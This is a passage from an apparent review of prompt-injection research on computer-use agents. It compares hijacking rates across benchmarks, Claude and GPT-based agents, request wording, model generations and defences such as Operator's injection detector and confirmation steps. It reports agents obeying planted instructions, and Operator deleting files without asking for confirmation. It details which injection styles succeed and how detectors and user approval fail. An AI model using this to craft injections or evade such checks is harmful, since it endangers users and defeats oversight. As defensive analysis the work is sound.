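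II-Bench has a similar order, with rates of 70% in the chat, 66% on the file store and 43% on the forum. Its chat attacker is a language model that plays a malicious expert and can carry on a conversation, so the chat tests differ from the others in more than the site. Zhang and colleagues attribute the forum's lower rate to the many unrelated threads and comments around the injected post. If they are right, the forum looks safer partly because agents overlook the injected text, rather than because they judge it untrustworthy.

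Among the newer models in the table, rates are lowest in the chat, but these rates are hard to interpret. The four agents finished only 29% to 48% of the user's own tasks in the chat, compared with about 90% or more on the other two sites. As Bai and colleagues warn, an agent that cannot get through the conversation may never carry out the attacker's instruction.

That problem does not affect the comparison between the forum and the file store. GPT-5.5 was hijacked in 6% of tests on the forum and 37% on the file store, and Operator with approval always given shows a similar gap. A document in a shared folder may look like something the user has already approved, while a forum comment comes from a stranger. But each site has its own three user tasks, so differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

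In RedTeamCUA, injections written as code generally worked better in the file store, where technical guides often contain commands, while those in plain language generally worked better in the chat. Neither form had a consistent advantage across all sites.

Zhang and colleagues report that code succeeded more often than plain language on all seven models, averaging 65% against 54%, and call it an amplifier that requires no extra effort from the attacker. Much of that gap comes from the mix of goals, because the social and navigational goals, which seldom worked, were written only in plain language. Without them, the plain-language rate rises to about 60%, and the gap almost disappears for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7-plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash but remains about twelve points for GPT-5-mini.

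### What the agent could see

Liao and colleagues gave the agents only screenshots in their main test. In a further test, they added the accessibility tree, a text description that computers normally produce for screen readers, covering the windows, buttons and text on the screen.

| Agent | Began the injected task: screenshot only / with tree | Finished it: screenshot only / with tree | Finished the user's task: screenshot only / with tree |
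|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adapted | 92% / 79% | 66% / 54% | 80% / 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adapted | 64% / 49% | 41% / 33% | 97% / 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specialised | 74% / 59% | 31% / 16% | 77% / 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adapted | 59% / 47% | 39% / 33% | 98% / 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, specialised | 64% / 54% | 43% / 39% | 96% / 84% |

Operator's success rate with approval always given fell from 31% to 21%. With its checks working, it rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.5%.

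The researchers suggest that agents recognise an injection more easily when they also receive it as text. The lower attempt rates support this, because they show that the agents were misled less often, not just that they failed more often to carry out the injected instructions. But added text did not always help. In the 2024 pop-up tests, a text listing and numbered tags made little difference to most models on the desktop, although the attacker could also write an entry in the listing.

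For the specialised agents, some of the tree's benefit came with a loss of ability. With the tree, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's completion rate on the user's tasks fell by 12 percentage points and Operator's fell by 16. The adapted Claude models' rates fell very little. Many real applications also provide an incomplete tree or none at all.

The comparison is also difficult because the percentages with the tree correspond to about 215 tests per agent, roughly a quarter of the full set, and may not cover the same mix of wordings. For GPT-4o and the specialised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drop is larger than any choice of wording could explain. But even without the tree, the adapted Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hijacked in only 33% of tests that combined precise requests with plain-language injections. If the tests with the tree were mostly of that kind, the tree may not have lowered this agent's hijacking rate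 at all.

### How much the user left to the page

In RedTeamCUA, a vague request asks the agent to install a package and says that a forum post has useful information. A precise request tells the agent to find the package's exact name in the post and install it with a particular tool. The researchers also tried a version in which the agent only has to find and report the right command and is explicitly told not to run it. They used only plain-language injections for this version.

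| Agent | Vague request | Precise request | Find and report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adapted | 66.8% | 65.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adapted | 45.6% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specialised | 34.4% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adapted | 44.2% | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, specialised | 47.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Operator, approval always given | 41.4% | 21.1% | 1.4% |

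Every agent was hijacked less often when the user's request was precise, though GPT-4o's rate barely changed. A request that already names the tool and the kind of information needed leaves less for the page to determine, and it makes an extra step stand out more. The effect was largest for Operator with approval always given, which was hijacked in 26% of forum tests with vague requests and 2% with precise ones.

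Newer models show the same pattern. In II-Bench, precise requests reduced the rate for all seven models by 15 to 30 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling from 75% to 45%. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) adapted 65 RedTeamCUA tests, allowed the agent 50 steps and removed clues that it was being tested. Without added protection, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B was hijacked in 46% of tests, counting any test where at least one of three runs was hijacked. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, also without added protection, was hijacked in 38% of tests with a single run of each. Both were most vulnerable when the user's request was vague.

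Precise wording helped much less in the chat. The specialised Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hijacked in exactly half of RedTeamCUA's chat tests with either wording, and GPT-4o's rate barely changed. In II-Bench, GLM-5V-Turbo agreed to send files to the chat attacker more often after a precise request (90%) than after a vague one (67%). Even when the user specifies the method, an instruction to consult the attacker still gives the agent its main reason to trust them.

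Telling the agents not to run anything had a far larger effect than precise wording. When the user asked them only to find and report a command, four of the six set-ups almost never carried out the injected action. The adapted Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried it out in 12% of tests, and GPT-4o did so in 37% of all tests and 58% of those in the chat.

The agents could have had these low rates without recognising the attack. Carrying out the injected step would have broken the user's explicit instruction, so an agent could avoid it just by following that instruction. The script also checked only for damage to the computer. An agent that copied the attacker's step into its answer would pass, and a user who trusted the answer might then run the command.

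## Whole tasks from start to finish: were more capable Claude models hijacked more often?

In RedTeamCUA's main experiment, the agent started on the page that held the injection. Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the tests from the beginning of the user's task, so the agent had to find the forum post, shared file or chat itself, with 50 steps instead of ten. They first tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and later added three newer models, all specialised agents. The attacks succeeded most often against Claude Opus 4.5. With its successor, the success rate fell back to its level at the start of the series.

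| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 37–63% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% | 35–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 69–91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 37–63% |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's standard formula for proportions, show how far chance alone could move a rate measured on about 50 tests. The abstract of Liao and colleagues' conference version still gives full-task rates of "up to 50%" and omits the higher figures for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

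Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were hijacked at about the same rate, but when attacks failed, the reasons were almost opposite for the two models.

### Reaching, attempting and completing

Liao and colleagues read the log of every full-task run by hand and recorded how it ended. When an attack on a Claude agent failed, the agent had done one of five things:

- never found the injection
- ignored it
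- said that it had detected it and avoided the harmful action
- said that it would follow it, then failed
- stopped without warning

These outcomes make it possible to split the success rate into three factors:

attack success rate = share of tests in which the agent reached the injection × share of those in which it attempted the injected task × share of attempts that it completed.

The formula used for WASP had only the last two factors. The split shows most for the oldest model and the two newest.

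| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the injection | 35 of 50 (70%) | 44 of 46 (96%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Attempted the injected task once there | 32 of 35 (91%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Completed it once begun | 25 of 32 (78%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| All three | 25 of 50 (50%) | 38 of 46 (83%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the product is 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.78 = 0.50. Of the 25 attacks that failed against it, 15 failed because it never found the page and seven because it started the injected task but could not finish it. In the other three, it reached the injected text but did not attempt the task, so resistance explains very few of the failures.

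After reaching the injection, Opus 4.5 was about as likely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt the injected task (89% against 91%), but it nearly always reached the injection and nearly always completed the task. Attacks succeeded 1.65 times as often against Opus 4.5. That ratio is the product of 1.37 for reaching the injection, 0.97 for attempting the task and 1.25 for completing it, so better navigation contributed more than better execution. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's willingness and Opus 4.5's competence would have had an attack success rate of about 85%, close to Opus 4.5's actual rate.

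Opus 4.6 reached the injection every time and completed every injected task it began, but it began only half of them. The most plausible explanation for the other 25 is that it recognised the injection much more often than Opus 4.5 did. It could have overlooked the text in some of those runs, but is unlikely to have done so in many, since Opus 4.5 was about as good at navigating the desktop and failed to attempt only five of the 44 injected tasks it reached.

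Opus 4.6's greater competence cancelled out the benefit. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to reach pages and complete tasks, Opus 4.6 would have had a rate of about 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.78 = 27%. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed equally often in tests where Opus 4.6 followed the injection and in tests where it didn't. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly in tests where Opus 4.6 would have refused anyway, the figure would be higher.

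### The two predictions

Different models in the series support each of the two rival predictions about better agents. Opus 4.5 supports the one by Evtimov and colleagues, which Liao and colleagues repeat on their project page. With that model, the protection that incompetence gave in WASP had almost disappeared, at least for the short destructive tasks in this set.

Opus 4.6's results support the prediction that better models will recognise planted instructions. Its attempt rate fell to about 50%, which was just enough to bring its success rate back down to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level.

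The trade-off can't continue on these tests because Opus 4.6 already reached every injection and completed every task it attempted. Any later change in the rate has to come almost entirely from the share of injections that the model agrees to follow. Greater competence could still raise the rate on harder injected tasks, such as finding a file and uploading it.

Anthropic had given Opus 4 specialised training and detection systems against injections, yet attacks on it succeeded about as often as attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The overall success rate doesn't show whether the training failed, because Opus 4 may have attempted the injected instructions less often but navigated better when it did, as happened with Opus 4.6.

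The user would have had little chance of noticing most of these attacks. Whenever an attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the full-task runs, the agent also finished the user's task.

### Chance, missing tests and the choice of tests

Opus 4.5's hijacking rate is 33 percentage points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 95% interval is roughly 15 to 50 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. The ten-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 is less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of 29. The apparent steady rise in the first table is therefore mostly due to Opus 4.5.

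There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Opus 4.5 to attempt the injected task. The interval for its 50% rate (37–63%) lies wholly below theirs (78–97% and 76–95%, respectively). It is less certain that the two earlier models were about equally likely to attempt it, because samples this small could hide a difference of ten points in either direction.

Some runs are also missing. Opus 4.5's rate is based on 46 of 50 tests. It would have been 76% if the attack had failed in all four missing tests and 84% if it had succeeded in all four, so the conclusion holds either way. The published outcomes for Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47, even in the latest version of the paper. This hardly affects its overall rate, since 28 of 47 and 30 of 50 both come to 60%. But the three unexplained runs could shift any of its factors by several points, so splitting that model's rate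 into factors is unreliable.

A more serious problem is that Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tests in which attacks had succeeded most often against the agents in their main experiment. The absolute rates are therefore much higher than a random selection would give. In the full set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the right page and had three runs at each test, and it began the injected task at least once in 64% of tests. In the selected tests, it attempted 91% of the injected tasks it reached, with only one run recorded per test.

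The selection also affects the comparison between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures helped determine which tests were included, while the newer models' results did not, so the list contains attacks suited to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's particular weaknesses. A newer model that was just as easy to mislead in general would probably do somewhat better on these tests. This makes the result for Opus 4.5 more striking, because its rate rose despite that advantage. For Opus 4.6, part of the drop in attempts may reflect the choice of tests.

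The list must also contain few file thefts, because no agent managed one on the forum or the file store in the main experiment. The completion rates of 97% and 100% come mostly from simple actions, such as deleting a file, and are weak evidence of how well Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would carry out a longer theft.

Saban objects that headline rates in this field tend to come from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each study. The second objection applies to the 83% for Opus 4.5, which is the highest of five rates on tests selected for being dangerous. It would therefore be a poor estimate of how often Claude agents in general follow injected instructions.

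The five models, all from Anthropic, belong to two separate lines, Sonnet and the larger, more expensive Opus. The rates are 48%, 83% and 50% within the Opus line, and 50% and 60% within the Sonnet line. Models from a developer with different training priorities might have shown a different pattern.

In Anthropic's own tests, by contrast, Opus 4.6 was hijacked more often than Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports that, with extended thinking on for both models, the company's computer-use figure was 0% for Opus 4.5, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 without safeguards. Those tests used different attacks from the full-task tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to conclude that Opus 4.6 resists injections better in general.

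### How hard the injections were to recognise

Liao and colleagues tried several defences on the same 50 tests, and most of the defences missed more than half of the injections. This suggests that the injected texts were not easy to spot, which makes Opus 4.6's refusals more meaningful.

One was LlamaFirewall, a set of protective tools from Meta. Its small text classifier, which looks for attempts to manipulate a model, received a text listing of each page and flagged none of the 50. Another was PromptArmor, which asks a general language model whether an input contains an injection. It did best with GPT-4o reading screenshots, which caught 30%. GPT-4.1 caught 28% from the text listings but only 2% from screenshots. By comparison, Opus 4.6 ignored half the injected tasks while also doing the user's work.

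These detectors judged a page on its own, whereas an agent can compare the instruction with the user's request and with what it has learned during the task. A detector also has to avoid flagging harmless pages, which a detection rate on 50 attacked pages doesn't measure.

A written warning had a larger effect. The researchers added a paragraph to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's standing instructions, warning that web pages might contain malicious instructions and telling it to keep to the user's goal. When the agent started on the injected page, this cut the attack success rate by nearly half, to around 50%. The older model could evidently recognise many of the injections once it was warned about them. Some of Opus 4.6's improvement may therefore come from checking for injections without a warning, rather than from a new ability to tell an attack from advice.

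Liao and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign 70B, which Meta's researchers had trained specifically to ignore injected instructions. It ran in the generic framework and read text listings because it cannot process images. It attempted the injected task in 52% of the tests and completed it in 32%, while Opus 4.6 attempted and completed it in 50%. The set-ups differ too much for a precise comparison, but the two agents attempted the injected task about equally often, and SecAlign, the less capable model, completed it less. SecAlign also completed fewer of the users' own tasks, only 68%.

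### Later models and the original injections

Repeats of these exact full-task runs on models newer than Opus 4.6 are hard to find. Researchers who reuse the sandbox often write new attacks for it. *ConArtist* (2026), for example, uses the forum setting but gives an adaptive attacker up to three attempts.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the closest match in *SIR*. Before trying their own attacks, they ran RedTeamCUA's original template on three models with the same 50-step limit. They drew 50 tests at random from the forum set, and a program checked the state of the machine afterwards.

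| Model | Original injection succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 8–29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1–14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0–7% |

Opus 4.6's 16% seems hard to reconcile with the 50% that Liao and colleagues found. Xiong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, which lowers the rate a little. Ten of their 50 tests asked the agent to send a file, a goal that must be rarer in the selected set. Xiong and colleagues also connected to Claude directly through Anthropic, while Liao and colleagues used Amazon's cloud service for at least the Sonnet models, so the protections around the model may have differed.

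The choice of tests probably accounts for most of the gap, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows a similar one. Across all the forum tests in RedTeamCUA's main experiment, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 28% of runs. In the 50 selected tests, they succeeded in 71% of the runs in which it reached the injection (25 of 35), about 2.6 times as often. For Opus 4.6, the rate in the selected tests was about three times the rate in the random ones. The comparison is rough, because the selected tests were not all on the forum and the main experiment allowed only ten steps.

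The same comparison leaves Opus 4.6's progress uncertain. On forum tests not selected for difficulty, its rate was 16%, compared with 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the interval for Opus 4.6 includes 28%.

The evidence of a real decline is stronger for Opus 4.8. The difference Xiong and colleagues found between 4.6 and 4.8 amounts to six tests, so it could be chance. But in the Qwen-CUA tests, Opus 4.8's attack success rates on RedTeamCUA's three sites were about 1%, 1% and 0%. If Bai and colleagues ran all 834 scored tests, those rounded figures allow for at most about nine successful attacks. Even if all nine were among the 50 most dangerous tests, the rate there would be 18%, far below Opus 4.6's 50%. An inability to carry out tasks can't explain the drop on the forum and the file store, because Opus 4.8 still completed most of the users' tasks there.

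These later results favour the prediction that better models recognise injections, but only for this injected text. The template had been public since 2025, and its wording is urgent and commanding. Xiong and colleagues think newer models recognise it when they first encounter it because of that wording. A model could learn to distrust such language without becoming much better at judging whether a stranger's advice serves the user.

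The II-Bench results give some reason to think this has happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which never completed the original injected task in Xiong and colleagues' 50 tests, showed intent to follow three quarters of II-Bench's social and navigational injections. However, a model may reasonably treat a request to star a repository as less dangerous than one to delete a system folder. It could therefore rarely follow RedTeamCUA's destructive commands but often follow injections that look harmless.

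## Operator with and without its confirmation steps and injection detector

Liao and colleagues credit Operator's checks with cutting its attack success rate from 30.9% to 7.6%, and conclude that future agents could benefit from asking permission before risky actions. But in the runs whose logs they read by hand, a detector accounted for most of the attacks stopped. The lower rate also depends on users being more careful than later studies have found them to be.

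### What each protection does

OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user for confirmation before it finalises an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, across 607 test tasks.

OpenAI designed the confirmation requests mainly to catch the model's own mistakes. In a trial of 100 ordinary tasks without protections, the model made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%.

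Confirmation steps have a weakness against attackers, because the request for confirmation can repeat the attacker's claims. In one of OpenAI's own examples of a successful defence, a planted email directs Operator to take a survey. Operator tells the user that they sent the email themselves and had asked for the survey, then asks whether to go ahead.

The injection detector is a separate model that monitors the screen and pauses Operator when it detects possible injected instructions. The user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. In OpenAI's test, the detector caught 76 of 77 injection attempts (99%) collected from red-teaming sessions. It would probably catch a smaller share of unfamiliar attacks. After one red-teaming session produced new attacks, OpenAI updated the detector and raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

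The detector also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. That is a low rate, but injections are rare too. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, users would see about 34 false warnings for every real one.

Operator also has a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user leaves the page. OpenAI trained the model to resist injections and tested it on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The model followed the planted instructions in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with added prompting alone, and 23% in its released form. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and the detector caught it.

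In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator from a GPT-4o-based model to one based on o3. Susceptibility on the same scenarios fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI kept the same detector, which it called the "primary layer of defense" (OpenAI, 2025). The o3 version did better in a later test of data theft through the browser, reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Without the detector, it resisted 75% of attacks that required the agent to fetch the sensitive data, compared with 58% for the GPT-4o version.

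Liao and colleagues tested the GPT-4o version through Microsoft's Azure service, where the protections work a little differently. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* describes three safety checks. One looks for malicious instructions in the screenshot, and the other two use the page address to spot sites that are irrelevant to the task or sensitive. When a check raises a warning, the developer's program has to acknowledge it before the agent can continue. Microsoft tells developers to let the user decide, but nothing in this process prevents a program from acknowledging every warning automatically.

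### The paired results

Liao and colleagues count a safety check as a block whenever it fires, but they count a request for approval as a block only if it comes during the injected action.

| Test and counting rule | User approves everything | Relevant pauses count as blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All tests, attack worked in at least one of three runs | 30.9% | 7.6% |
| All tests, at least two runs | 16.4% | 1.1% |
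| All tests, all three runs | 6.0% | 0.12% |
| All tests, average per run | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| 50 high-risk tests, starting on the injected page | 94% | 46% |
| The same 50 tests as full tasks | 42% | 10% |

The percentages for all tests are out of 832. With the checks counted, the attack worked at least once in 63 tests, but in 54 of them it worked in only one of three runs. It worked in all three runs in just one test, compared with 50 when the user approved everything. Getting past the checks was therefore mostly a matter of chance, since the same text on the same page usually failed on another run.

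That luck is only partly reassuring, because the successes were spread over many tests. If every run had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the attack would have worked at least once in 8.5% of tests, close to the actual 7.6%. Repeated attempts therefore raised the chance of at least one success almost as much as independent attempts would have. An attacker who leaves a comment on a busy forum may get many attempts, one for each agent that reads it.

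The checks helped most in the chat, where they cut the number of tests with a successful attack from 113 to 16. The number fell from 103 to 31 on the file store and from 41 to 16 on the forum. About half of the remaining successes were on the file store. Its technical guides contain many legitimate commands, which may make a planted one harder to spot.

The attacker had three runs per test for the 94% and 46% figures, but only one for the full-task figures. Because there were so few tests, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 21% for the 10% figure and from 29% to 56% for the 42% figure. The checks clearly help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

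The written warning that Liao and colleagues tried on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about as well as Operator's confirmation steps and injection detector. The warning lowered the rate for the version of Operator that approves everything from 94% to around 50%, while the checks lowered it to 46%.

### Which protection stopped the attacks

The hand-read logs of the 50 full tasks show how each run ended.

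| Outcome | User approves everything | Relevant pauses count as blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A safety check halted the agent | – | 30 |
| Operator asked to approve the injected action | – | 3 |
| Agent never found the injection | 11 | 4 |
| Agent ignored it | 16 | 6 |
| Agent began the injected task but failed | 2 | 2 |
| Attack succeeded | 21 | 5 |

The checks stopped 33 runs, 30 through the detector and three through a request for approval. Successful attacks fell by only 16, because many of the attacks in the stopped runs would probably have failed anyway. Runs in which the agent ignored the injection or never found it fell by 17. The runs with and without the checks were separate, so comparing them can't show which stops prevented harm. But even if all three approval requests prevented successful attacks, the detector would still account for 13 of the 16.

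The larger experiment is consistent with this. With the checks counted, the share of runs in which Operator began the injected task fell from 29% to 5.5%, while the share of begun tasks that it finished fell only from 60% to 53%. A detector that reacts to text on the screen should mostly prevent attempts. A request for approval comes after the agent has decided on an action, so it should mostly prevent completion. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o judged the attempts and may not have counted runs that ended in a request for approval as attempts.

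These results don't show how well confirmations would work alone, because the detector reads the screen as soon as the injection appears and often halts Operator before the model can request confirmation. Liao and colleagues didn't report a fair test, which would switch the detector off and have the user refuse every harmful request.

Confirmations still appear to have been weak on this desktop. Attacks succeeded in 73 runs across 63 tests, and the scoring rule implies that Operator did not ask for approval of the injected action in any of those runs. In 49 of the 63 tests, the injected action was to delete, alter or lock files.

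OpenAI's 92% may not carry over to such a setting. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in March 2025, it warned that the model was less used to environments outside the browser and recommended human oversight there. The difference in standing instructions may matter too. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the consumer version's instructions, which Johann Rehberger had obtained. They tell Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, including deletions, but not before intermediate steps. RedTeamCUA's instructions had no confirmation rule, and its injection template makes the harmful action look like an intermediate step.

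The detector also did worse than in OpenAI's own test. Operator reached the injection in 46 of the 50 full tasks, and the detector halted it in 30 of those (65%, compared with 99% in OpenAI's test). The best general-purpose detector scored 30% on the same tests, although Operator's detector had several screenshots to work with.

### Would the user refuse?

Both protections end with a question to a person. The rates of 7.6% and 10% therefore assume that the user always refuses, even when the detector rather than the model raised the alarm. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that supervision can be unreliable and included the approve-everything version for that reason. Real users fall somewhere in between. If a user approves a share *a* of the harmful requests, and each run contains one such decision, then

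success rate per run = 2.9% + *a* × (17.7% − 2.9%).

Two studies from 2026 give an idea of *a*. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers use one of four interfaces to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. With a conventional prompt and a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. At that rate, injections against Operator would succeed in about 11% of runs, nearly four times the figure that assumes users refuse every unsafe request.

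Participants were far less cautious in the second study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The study had 1,053 paid testers work with the company's coding agent and, once per session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If Operator's users refused as rarely, its rate would be about 16%, almost as high as if they checked nothing.

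Neither study used Operator's own screens. A warning about malicious instructions would probably make more people refuse than a routine request to run a command. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers met an unsafe request every other time, which should have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. Anthropic's testers, however, were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also published its result in support of replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison.

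In the coding study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in normal use. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence that they approve carelessly. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything. They may review a plan for a whole task more carefully than the fiftieth request to run a command.

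Incident reports point to the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without revealing what the script would do. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of everyday AI use, found that people were often unaware of lapses in their own oversight.

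Experienced users may monitor agents differently rather than less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent goes off task over many steps, but it is less useful against an injected command that deletes a folder in one step.

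### From approving each action to automated review

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a terminal in ChatGPT agent, which kept Operator's confirmations and watch mode. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that called for it, about the same as Operator, and OpenAI reports a rate of 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions. However, AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent can sometimes carry on when the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback.

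Anthropic has moved further away from asking users to approve each action. In November 2025, it let users of its browser extension approve a plan once and leave Claude to work within it, according to the *Claude in Chrome release notes*. This may suit users who check plans more closely than individual commands, but they approve the plan before Claude has read the pages that might contain an injection. Anthropic was more cautious when it gave Claude control of the whole desktop through the Claude Code app. It left the feature off by default and had Claude ask before each action.

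In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two components. One scans incoming content for injections and warns the agent, and the other reviews each potentially risky action before it runs. The second receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages, so planted text can't reach it directly. Operator's detector, by contrast, checks the screen for an attack and lets the user decide whether to allow the action.

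In the study with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

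### Keeping requests for irreversible actions

More confirmation requests make an agent less autonomous, because it can't work unattended if it has to wait for its user. Answering the requests also takes time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt and 33 seconds on the interface that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. At 33 seconds each, twenty requests would take 11 minutes. Liao and colleagues see an inherent trade-off here and argue that truly autonomous agents need to be able to refuse harmful instructions without human help.

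An agent could request confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo. Users would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for such actions, and OpenAI's current developer guide, *Computer use*, recommends keeping a person involved in high-impact ones. ChatGPT agent's near-perfect record of requesting confirmation before payments shows that a model can be trained to do so reliably for a well-defined category of actions.

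A confirmation step works only if something first recognises that the action needs confirmation. Operator often deleted files from a terminal without asking, even though such deletions are among the hardest computer actions to reverse. A framework could pause before every deletion regardless of the model's judgment, but ordinary work involves many deletions, so the number of confirmation requests would rise again.

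Some harmful actions also look harmless on their own. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so a request that shows only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

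The content of a confirmation request can therefore matter as much as its frequency. When the interface showed the user's original restriction, the history of the file and the combined effect of the steps, volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests instead of 55%. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The further reduction from organising the facts could be due to chance. With a 24% approval rate, the formula above would give an attack success rate against Operator of about 6.5% per run, more than double the rate calculated for a user who never makes a mistake.

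## The same model in different agent frameworks, and tests of open-weight agents

Developers add confirmation steps and detectors to a framework for safety. The rest of the framework can matter too, because it determines what the model sees, how many actions it takes at once and whether it works from the user's own words or from another model's instructions. Three studies ran the same model in more than one framework and found differences of 1 to 80 percentage points in how often it carried out injected instructions. In each study, something else changed along with the framework, and that accounts for some of the difference.

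### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five mock sites

For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and placed a visible injection on each. The injection was a pop-up on the first three, a chat message on Messenger and an email on the email service. The user asked for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses or a summary of the day's news.

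The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two frameworks. Anthropic's computer-use framework gave it access to a whole machine, including local files and a terminal. Browser Use, an open-source framework, confined it to a web browser. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Site | Anthropic's framework: cases | Began / finished | Browser Use: cases | Began / finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 60 | 47.8% / 31.7% | 19 | 100% / 100% |
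| Booking.com | 60 | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19 | 100% / 98.3% |
| BBC News | 60 | 19.4% / 16.7% | 19 | 100% / 96.5% |
| Messenger | 13 | 59.0% / 46.2% | 10 | 23.3% / 16.7% |
| Email | 26 | 38.5% / 37.2% | 20 | 41.7% / 36.7% |

On the mock Amazon, Claude finished about a third of the injected tasks in Anthropic's framework and all of them in Browser Use. On Messenger, it finished more injected tasks in Anthropic's framework than in Browser Use.

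The two frameworks were tested on different cases, however. Of the 306 cases, 219 were for Anthropic's framework and 87 for Browser Use, and the attacker's goals differed between the two sets. All 19 Browser Use cases on Amazon asked the agent to fill in a form with data from the user's Google Drive, and some also asked it to edit or delete the file afterwards. Only 21 of the 60 Amazon cases for Anthropic's framework were form-filling attacks like these, and they used files on the machine instead of in Drive. The others asked the agent to upload a file, or to fetch instructions or a script from elsewhere and carry them out. Running a downloaded script is harder to mistake for part of a shopping task than filling in a form is.

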